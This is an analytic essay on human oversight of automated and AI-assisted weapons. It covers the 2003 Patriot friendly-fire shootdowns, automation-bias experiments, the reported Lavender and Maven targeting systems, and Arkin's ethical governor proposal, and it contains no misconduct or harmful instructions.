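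Britain has moved further than Australia towards formal rules. Ministry of Defence organisations must follow its policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, while the Australian method is advice from a workshop. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) describes an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, set up in 2021 to provide expert advice, scrutiny and challenge. The panel only advises, so somebody else has to decide whether to halt a project. In the radar's case, the person responsible for the terrain warning would need the authority to keep the launcher disconnected until every commander had passed the test.

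## Patriot air defence in 2003 and experiments on checking machine advice

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. People could have stopped both engagements, but their equipment showed them an enemy missile. Official inquiries reconstructed what went wrong, and laboratory experiments help explain why the people in charge missed the mistake.

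Patriot was rule-based automation, not modern AI. Its computer compared each object on the radar with criteria engineers had written, such as how a certain type of missile flies. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes conventional automated weapons, which typically follow fixed rules, from weapons that depend on neural networks and are harder to interpret. The shootdowns therefore aren't evidence of how well a neural network would classify aircraft. But Patriot's crews had about a minute to decide whether to believe a machine's label, and operators of newer systems can face the same problem.

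### From semi-automatic to automatic

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human only on the loop. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are more likely. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, took part in early studies suggesting that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use it.

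That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scud missiles. A ballistic missile leaves too little time for an operator to handle each step of an engagement. According to Hawley, the Army was so pleased with Patriot after the war that it began to rely on automatic mode more than it should have.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot battery detected it. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signals. The missile seemed to be coming straight at them.

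The crew checked the track with "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code. They received no answer and had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the pilot and navigator died instantly.

The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from missiles, but its rules of engagement let it fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. The crew had followed those rules. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and disciplined no one, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

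The British board found that several safeguards had failed, each for a different reason.

- **Classification.** Engineers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The board thought they should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have.
- **Identification.** The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send the encrypted challenge, but nobody had loaded the codes for an unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used.
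- **Communications.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew were working apart from their headquarters.
- **Airspace.** The people who planned the route back to base had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were.
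- **Training.** The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats, with little attention to Iraqi weapons or false alarms.

FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained and had up to 50 tracks to monitor. They had also successfully engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before, which is unlikely to have made them more sceptical of the next warning.

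The board believed that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Waiting was therefore the best check they had. But it could have killed them if the symbol had been right, and they could not tell from their screen whether it was.

### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before any further launch. Hawley reports that they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

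On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also labelled its track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. Each report made the others seem more credible, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

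Hawley gives a different account, in which electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, its seeker picked up White's jet.

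The two accounts disagree about what appeared on the radar and whether the command centre meant to fire. Central Command's summary did not explain why operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile. If Hawley is right, the extra safeguard led to the launch, and an officer caused it without deciding to fire. If Central Command is right, the second battery's report was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two similar radars with the same software can easily make the same error.

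They also differ on blame. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair because it was made with hindsight and the officer had done what the Army trained him to do.

The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. They launched no more missiles in that war. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask for permission, so the restriction effectively removed the defence against these missiles as well as the risk of friendly fire. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

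### Few missiles, many friendly aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The panel blamed the friendly-fire incidents on poor identification of friend or foe (IFF), weak links between air-defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq there were only nine missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition flights.

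That ratio matters more than it may appear. Let *F* be the number of friendly flights, *p* the share that the system mistakes for missiles, and *M* the number of real missiles. If the system recognises every real missile, the share of its missile warnings that are false is

*Fp* / (*Fp* + *M*).

Suppose the system mislabels one flight in 10,000. With 41,000 flights and nine missiles, it would raise about four false warnings, or 31 per cent of all its warnings. If it mislabelled one flight in 1,000, 82 per cent of its warnings would be false. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, fewer than one warning in 200 would be false at the lower error rate.

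These error rates are invented, but they show why a crew can be right to trust the same software in one war and not in another. A crew told only that the software is very accurate cannot tell whether to trust it in the current war. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot's major actions, with new software, displays and training to support that control.

### Why the crews trusted the system

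Hawley argues that the Army had prepared its crews badly for this kind of work. After the 1991 war, it reduced their experience and training. The remaining training relied heavily on rote drills, which a crew passed by carrying out the right steps in the right order. Such drills make crews fast but don't teach them to notice when a situation doesn't fit the drill.

He had warned about this in a 1992 paper on automation in air defence, but says the warning had no effect. More than a decade later, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

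The job itself also makes it hard for operators to stay ready to act. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People lose concentration when nothing unusual happens for hours. They also know less about the current situation than they would if they were controlling the equipment themselves, so in an emergency they need time to catch up and don't have it. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

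The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added more oversight of decisions to fire, and began teaching trainees to question a classification. But Hawley found in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became really proficient. Similar mistakes kept happening in tests of new Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script.

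He still thinks automatic operation is sometimes necessary. A large missile attack could overwhelm a crew that insisted on examining every track, so too little trust in the system can be as dangerous as too much.

### The case that the faults were repairable

Others attribute the same events to a combination of ordinary faults. Ivor Caplin, then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the loss of the Tornado had no single cause, and he named the IFF failure as one of several factors (Caplin, 2004). An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, also blames several problems that compounded one another, and draws lessons for Australia's new missile system.

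On this view, the remedy is to fix the faults, which doesn't require anyone to watch a screen more closely. Engineers can narrow the classification criteria, and planners can give returning aircraft safe corridors. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists satellite radios for command centres and better classification software among the improvements the Army had already made.

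People can also misidentify aircraft for reasons unrelated to automatic firing. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea and destroyed one. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found the incident entirely avoidable and blamed established patterns of miscommunication and oversights. The Navy's summary, which SeaWaves published, also cites too little joint training and the crew's failure to challenge one another forcefully.

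In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reported the incident while the cause was still under investigation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one crewed fighter was believed to be responsible, which would mean a human pilot made the mistake.

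The repair argument explains the cause well, since the battery would not have classified the Tornado as a missile if the aircraft's IFF had responded. It is less convincing about human control, because the Defense Science Board examined the same technical faults and still wanted operators to have more say. IFF had also performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Until such a fault is fixed, the crew is the last safeguard, even if it may not be a good one.

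An essay in War on the Rocks takes the repair argument further. It argues that human control is sometimes impossible, as with ships' automatic defences, and that an illusion of control can distract people from other ways to make a weapon safe.

### Control in name only

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Tom Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied well-known failures. They argue that decades of automation have gradually reduced meaningful human control over particular uses of force, setting a bad precedent for what counts as control. Every state with such a system can say that an operator is in charge, and a diplomat negotiating rules for new weapons can then cite air defence as proof that this much control is acceptable.

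US air and missile defences have long had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement that Hawley, an insider, says nobody has clearly defined. He writes that developers and users confidently claim to meet it, sometimes with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

This evidence shows that human control can be nominal, though it is less clear that air defence changed what governments regard as normal. Governments might have accepted a limited role for operators anyway, because incoming missiles leave little choice. The precedent is most worrying when a weapon is used to attack rather than defend, and when operators have more time to decide.

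*Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark's written evidence to a House of Lords committee, distinguishes genuine from illusory control by asking whether people control the critical functions, whether they can act in time, whether they trust the machine too much, whether it would be fair to blame them, and whether the design secures their control. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado meets the first test, since the British board describes the crew as launching the missile. The crew does badly on the others, because they had a minute to act but no useful information to check, and they were trained to trust the machine's label.

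Enemark also observes that people in a fast, confusing situation may feel they have no choice but to trust a machine. That seems closer to what happened here than the laziness that "automation bias" usually suggests, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did check and got no reply.

### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can separate these explanations by giving people correct information and seeing whether they use it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick did this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students did a simulated flight task in which they had to watch gauges and respond to events. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect.

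When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, while students without an aid responded to 97 per cent of the same events. The aid also gave some wrong advice, which students followed in about 65 per cent of cases even though the gauges contradicted it. Psychologists call missing an unflagged event an omission error and following wrong advice a commission error.

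Such an aid can still be worth having. If people respond to everything it flags and to 59 per cent of what it misses, it must flag more than about 93 per cent of events for them to do better than unaided people. That standard would be hard for a warning system to meet in a new theatre of war, and the calculation leaves out the harm from wrong advice.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people use AI advice on a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a brief introduction to AI could leave an operator overconfident. But Horowitz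 and Kahn could not randomly assign people's experience of AI. Their participants were also members of the public, so the result may not hold for soldiers.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran a harder test in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission decided whether a target was an enemy, and then heard an AI's opinion, which was random. When it disagreed with them, they changed their minds more than half the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. The participants knew the task was a simulation, though the researchers had shown them images of the harm a wrong strike could do.

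The broadest evidence from that period is a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. That loss averaged 0.23 standard deviations and was concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make results worse when the AI was better.

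AI has improved a great deal since these experiments, so there are probably more tasks today on which a person's corrections do more harm than good. That doesn't settle who should decide about a weapon, because rare mistakes that kill people can barely change an average across ordinary cases. A Patriot crew with a full air picture might have been worse than the computer at spotting missiles but better at recognising a returning Tornado.

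More recent medical evidence suggests that better models and trained users have not removed the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Half could consult correct advice from a language model, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 85 per cent and the second 73 per cent. The study was small, and it compared bad advice with good advice, so it does not show how the doctors would have done without any.

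### Remedies and the time they take

One remedy is to let people see the machine fail before they depend on it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated fault finder. Students who had seen it give wrong diagnoses in training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could be wrong. A few students still accepted a false diagnosis.

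Warnings and extra people seem to help less. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested both in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and crews of two made as many mistakes as people working alone. This fits the F/A-18 case, in which several crews strengthened one another's belief in the same missile.

Another remedy is to make people think for themselves before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared three ways of doing this, using a task about healthier meals. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but people liked them less.

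In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays. Asking them for a provisional answer before showing them the AI's advice did not make them take longer, but it made them less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Holbrook's participants also judged first, but they usually changed their answers when the AI disagreed.

Workload also affects how well people monitor automation. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied people monitoring an automated system. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all of its failures. When they had two other tasks, they caught about a third if the automation was consistently reliable, and about 82 per cent if its reliability varied so that they kept meeting failures.

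| Remedy | Effect in experiments | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with real failures | More checking, though some errors remain | Longer training, and more checking during use |
| Judging before seeing advice | Less overreliance, but people may reject good advice too | None measurable for the radiologists |
| A forced wait | Less overreliance, as one of several designs tested together | 30 seconds for each decision |
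| Fewer simultaneous tasks | Far more failures caught | Little per decision, but more staff for the same work |

A 30-second wait would have used half of the minute the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. It might have saved the aircraft, because the system would probably have reclassified the track, but the same wait could be fatal in a real attack. Giving each operator fewer tracks to watch would not slow an engagement, although an army short of crews would have to find more or defend fewer places.

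All of these remedies encourage people to compare a machine's advice with something else, and they worked best when participants had good information of their own. The Tornado crew had very little. The most useful remedy for them was probably the head of RAF Strike Command's addition to the board's recommendations, to test every aircraft's IFF with a controller after take-off. The crew could then have learned that their IFF was silent while they still had time to act.

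## AI that recommends targets in Gaza and in the US military

Targeting software can give an intelligence analyst a list of thousands of people or buildings to judge, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had to judge one radar track at a time. The software is a decision-support system, so a person still chooses what to attack, but that person may check very little before choosing. The two best-known cases are Israel's Lavender and the US military's Maven Smart System. Most of the detail about Lavender comes from anonymous officers whose account the Israeli military denies, and most of the detail about Maven comes from officials who are promoting it.

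### From data to an approved target

Systems differ, but a recommendation usually passes through six steps, and errors can enter at each one.

1. **Collection.** The military gathers phone records, intercepted messages, drone video, satellite images and other intelligence. Some of it will be old or linked to the wrong person. A phone that a fighter used last month may now be his brother's.
2. **Matching or scoring.** One kind of model compares shapes in an image with labelled examples of, say, missile launchers. Another scores people by how closely their behaviour resembles that of known fighters. If some of those "known fighters" were really civilians, the model will look for more civilians like them.
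3. **Threshold and ranking.** Somebody decides how high a score must be before a candidate goes on the list. A lower threshold finds more fighters but also wrongly marks more civilians.
4. **Review.** An analyst checks the candidate. If the analyst sees only the data that produced the score, the check may repeat the software's mistake.
5. **Approval.** A commander weighs the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians and chooses a weapon. The estimate of who is in the building may be wrong.
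6. **Strike.** Hours may have passed since the approval, and the target may have left.

An analyst who starts with a flagged name on the list may also look for a reason to remove it, instead of asking whether there is enough evidence to attack. Wood and colleagues warn that the way a system presents its recommendations can predispose people to accept them, and that such tools let people offload the decision about who might live or die. By contrast, the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, as Human Rights Watch (2024) points out.

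### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

In April 2024, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reported the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI targeting tools. They said the Lavender system analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Four of the officers said it had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants.

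At first Lavender was an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. According to the officers, the army then let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For suspected junior militants, the only check on identity was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women. One senior officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

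This check could not detect when Lavender had marked the wrong man. The senior officer said most mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or somebody else. Lavender also sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the examples of Hamas operatives used in training included civil defence workers.

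A second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when marked people entered their family homes. Two of the officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war, and three said it attacked junior militants only with unguided bombs. If these accounts are correct, people set those policies, and much of the harm would have happened even if the list of targets had been perfectly accurate.

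Abraham also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. In the +972 Magazine podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says he wants at least three sources, and often four or five, for claims that rest on testimony alone. Support for his details varies. Four officers gave the figure of 37,000, but the 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of their own routine, which may not have been typical.

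Human Rights Watch examined the same lecture and concluded that it described Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The method is positive-unlabelled learning, in which a model is trained on data about suspected members and then searches for similar people in a much larger population whose status is unconfirmed. The organisation also confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that works like "Where's Daddy?". It could not establish when or where the military had used any of these tools, or what other intelligence the military had combined with them.

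### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the officers' account in a response to the Guardian. The IDF said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom the army may attack. It said that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and commanders to assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

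In June 2024 the IDF published a longer statement confirming that it uses both Lavender and the Gospel, a tool that proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The IDF described both as tools that support intelligence analysts (IDF, 2024).

The claim that the IDF has no predictive system is hard to believe. The officer from Unit 8200 said in his lecture that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, although he stressed that people make the final decisions. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (December 2023) reported that the military itself said it was using AI to select many of its targets in real time.

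The statement about directives is more plausible, and it contradicts the officers less directly than it seems to. An army's directives can require an independent examination while officers under pressure only check whether a voice is male. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* relays the Guardian's interviews, in which officers said that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser signed it off, but that pressure to find targets faster grew after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

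It is still unclear how carefully people reviewed the list. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives outsiders access to its systems. The access logs would be especially useful because they might show what each analyst opened and for how long. Without such evidence, nobody outside the military can say whether a Lavender rating led to a particular strike.

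### What the reported figures would imply

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and 10 per cent of them were not militants, it wrongly marked 3,700. The officers did not say how many of the people on the list the army attacked, so this figure cannot be read as a number of deaths. The 10 per cent is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, for example, the true error rate could easily have been from 7 to 13 per cent, or between about 2,400 and 5,000 people.

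The threshold matters more than the sample size. Suppose 40,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents were militants. A list of 37,000 people with a 10 per cent error rate would include 33,300 of them, and the software would have wrongly marked only about one in 600 other residents. If the army lowered the threshold so that the software found 2,000 more militants but wrongly marked one in 300 other residents, the list would grow to about 42,800 people, about 18 per cent of whom would not be militants.

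These figures are invented, but Abraham reports a similar change. The senior officer said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it didn't have enough targets, and that the definition of a Hamas operative was at times broadened to include civil defence workers and police. Accuracy of 90 per cent at one threshold is weak evidence of accuracy at another. The sample was also checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is not the same as being a lawful target. One source asked whether somebody who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it years ago, should count as an operative.

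One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, or about a month for 77 analysts working eight hours every day. RUSI describes the Israeli directorate that produces targets as having hundreds of soldiers and analysts. They had other work, but they could probably have checked the names much more thoroughly if commanders had been willing to wait.

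### The Maven Smart System

Maven began in 2017 as a project to apply machine learning to drone video. Google was its first technology partner but left in 2018 after employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven now combines data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, radar and intercepted signals. Vision models draw yellow boxes around potential targets and blue ones around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Maven also recommends a weapon for each target.

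Maven therefore covers the process from detecting an object to proposing how to attack it, which is more than Lavender reportedly does. Its best-documented task, recognising military equipment in images, is also easier to check than a prediction that someone belongs to Hamas, because an analyst can see a missile launcher in a picture but not a person's allegiance.

The US military used Maven in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports what two Pentagon officials said about Maven at a conference in September. The table compares their claims with two from Tom's Hardware.

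| Claim | Who made it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, quoted by Harper | How many of the targets Maven found, and how people checked them |
| Maven has more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January | James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, quoted by Harper | How many of them work on targeting |
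| Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour | Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, quoted by Tom's Hardware | How many recommendations people accept |
| About 20 people matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 Iraq war | An unattributed report about an Army corps, relayed by Tom's Hardware | Whether their targets were as accurate |

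Many of Maven's users may not work on targeting. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting among Maven's newer uses. The user counts may not be comparable either, since Tom's Hardware reported just over 20,000 active users in March.

These claims establish that the US military used Maven widely in targeting, but they don't show that AI chose any particular target, including in the strike on a primary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. That strike killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. A Bloomberg report on AI and targeting, which NDTV published, mentions the strike but does not attribute it to AI.

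### A network of AI agents

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Stanley described an "interoperable network of AI agents" that would give commanders better information faster, with human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Tucker (2026) noted continuing concerns about the power of software agents and how to govern them.

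A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The same article, in NDTV, reported that revised targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine a possible future.

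Agents could also weaken human control without firing a weapon, by doing more of the work before a person sees any of it. Suppose one agent identifies a building as a command post, a second estimates how many civilians are inside, and a third recommends a bomb. If all three rely on a map that shows how the building was used ten years ago, the commander receives three results that agree but are all wrong. In the F/A-18 case of 2003, a second Patriot battery seemed to confirm the first one's mistake in much the same way.

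According to the Tom's Hardware article, which SoylentNews reposted, Whitworth said that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026, with no human hands involved in preparing or distributing it. A person would still approve a strike, but might be the first to look at the evidence for it.

Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit. He added that people must have confidence that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", AP reported. The Pentagon's phrase about human judgement expresses the same aim, but an engineer could not test a system against that phrase. The network would need requirements for what a person sees and does before approving a target.

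### What makes approval a decision

A person who approves a target makes a real decision only if they have enough time, independent evidence and the authority to refuse, and if there is a record of what happened. A system can have a human in the loop without meeting any of these conditions.

If *N* people review *r* recommendations an hour and do nothing else, they have an average of 60*N*/*r* minutes for each one. At 1,000 recommendations an hour, 20 people would have 72 seconds for each and 2,000 people would have two hours.

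A large number of strikes does not prove that people rushed. The US military struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 342 a day. If each target took one person an hour to check, 43 people working eight-hour shifts could check a day's targets. The military has far more people than that, so its pace is compatible with either careful or careless review. To tell which it was, an investigator would need to know how many people checked the targets and how long they took.

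Evidence is independent if it could show that the software is wrong. Suppose a man's rating is high because his phone was once in contact with militants. Rechecking the phone records will not reveal that he bought the phone second-hand last week, but a recent photograph or a report from somebody who knows him might. The voice check that the Israeli officers described provided new information, but only about the target's sex.

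The evidence also has to be recent. The officers told Abraham that the army sometimes bombed a house when the target was not inside, because nobody had verified his location in real time. Engineers could therefore make approvals expire after a set period, or whenever new information contradicts the evidence behind them.

Authority to refuse means a reviewer can reject a target without having to prove the software wrong, and without being punished for slowing things down. The officers said they were essentially asked to treat Lavender's output as an order, and that superiors shouted at them to bring more targets. Officers can also have too much authority. One source said he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level to make.

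A useful record would contain the score, the threshold in force that day, the evidence the reviewer opened, the time spent and the reason for approving or refusing. Human Rights Watch complains that machine-learning systems lack the documentation needed to assign responsibility. Part of this is hard to fix, because it may not be possible to tell why a model gave someone a high score. But software can easily log what the reviewer looked at, which would help the approving officer explain the decision later.

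An army, like a software team, could also test its reviewers by planting errors, in this case false targets, provided that a safeguard stopped anyone from attacking them.

### Whether the tools make strikes more careful

The best argument for these tools is that careful targeting depends on information, and software can find relevant facts that people would miss. An analyst working by hand may not notice that a building on the target list is marked as a school on a public map. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated check against sources like Google Maps could flag such anomalies for a person to review. Under the revised US doctrine, AI is similarly expected to check whether data from several platforms agree. Maven's blue boxes could serve the same purpose, provided the list of no-strike zones is complete.

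Software could also be steadier than people. The senior Israeli officer told Abraham he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. If a tool cut the work of assembling a target file from three hours to one, an analyst could spend the two hours saved looking for reasons not to attack. In a Washington Post report that the NZ Herald reprinted, the IDF said these tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. It has not published data that would let anyone test these claims.

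Critics reply that armies use the saved time to find more targets. Sylvia (2025) accepts that a reliable system with a high threshold would reduce the risk of misidentifying civilians, but concludes that the IDF has used AI to expand and speed up its targeting. The commander of Unit 8200 had set out that aim in a 2021 book, where he described people as a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. OPB reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023. The US military expects AI to increase the tempo of operations, according to the doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed.

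Greater accuracy would not necessarily reduce the total harm. If a tool halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but the army carries out five times as many strikes, the army will hit two and a half times as many wrong targets. The extra strikes would also hit more of the right targets, which might shorten the war in some cases. But an army that makes this argument needs evidence about the war as a whole, not just a lower error rate per strike.

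The IDF's defenders could also object that the critics blame software for human policy. If the officers are right about the rules, people decided to attack junior militants at home and to accept 15 civilian deaths for each of them. But the policy depended on the software. In the +972 Magazine podcast, Abraham argues that the army could not have marked tens of thousands of people without AI, because at the start of the war it did not know who most of the junior militants were. The older procedure also limited how many people the army could target, because each one took so much work.

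The critics are more convincing on Gaza, because most of the testimony describes commanders asking for more targets and analysts doing less checking. The evidence on the US military is too limited for a similar judgement, but the organisations that should check its targeting appear to have shrunk. According to a Brennan Center report cited in the SoylentNews repost, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office and closed its centre for civilian protection.

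An army that wanted the benefits without the extra errors could limit the list to the number of targets its reviewers can check. Twenty people who need half an hour for each target can check 40 an hour. Software that can generate 1,000 would then have to hold back the other 960 until reviewers were free to check them.

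## Ronald Arkin's proposal for weapons with built-in ethics

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted weapons to be able to stop unlawful attacks themselves, instead of leaving that entirely to the people who review an army's targets. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack a robot is about to make against encoded laws of war and rules of engagement (a military's own orders about when its forces may fire). The governor blocks any attack that they forbid.

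Arkin named the "ethical governor" after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. The US Army Research Office funded the work, and Arkin's laboratory tested a prototype in simulation.

### One air strike, step by step

In one demonstration, a simulated uncrewed aircraft patrols a fixed route and is permitted to attack enemy forces inside two designated zones. It detects a small enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The ordinary control software proposes an attack, and the governor then works through five steps.

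1. **Evidence.** The governor turns sensor data, maps and orders into statements such as "the target is inside the zone". Separate perception software must classify each target and say how certain it is. The governor treats the target as identified only if that certainty reaches a threshold that people set before the mission.
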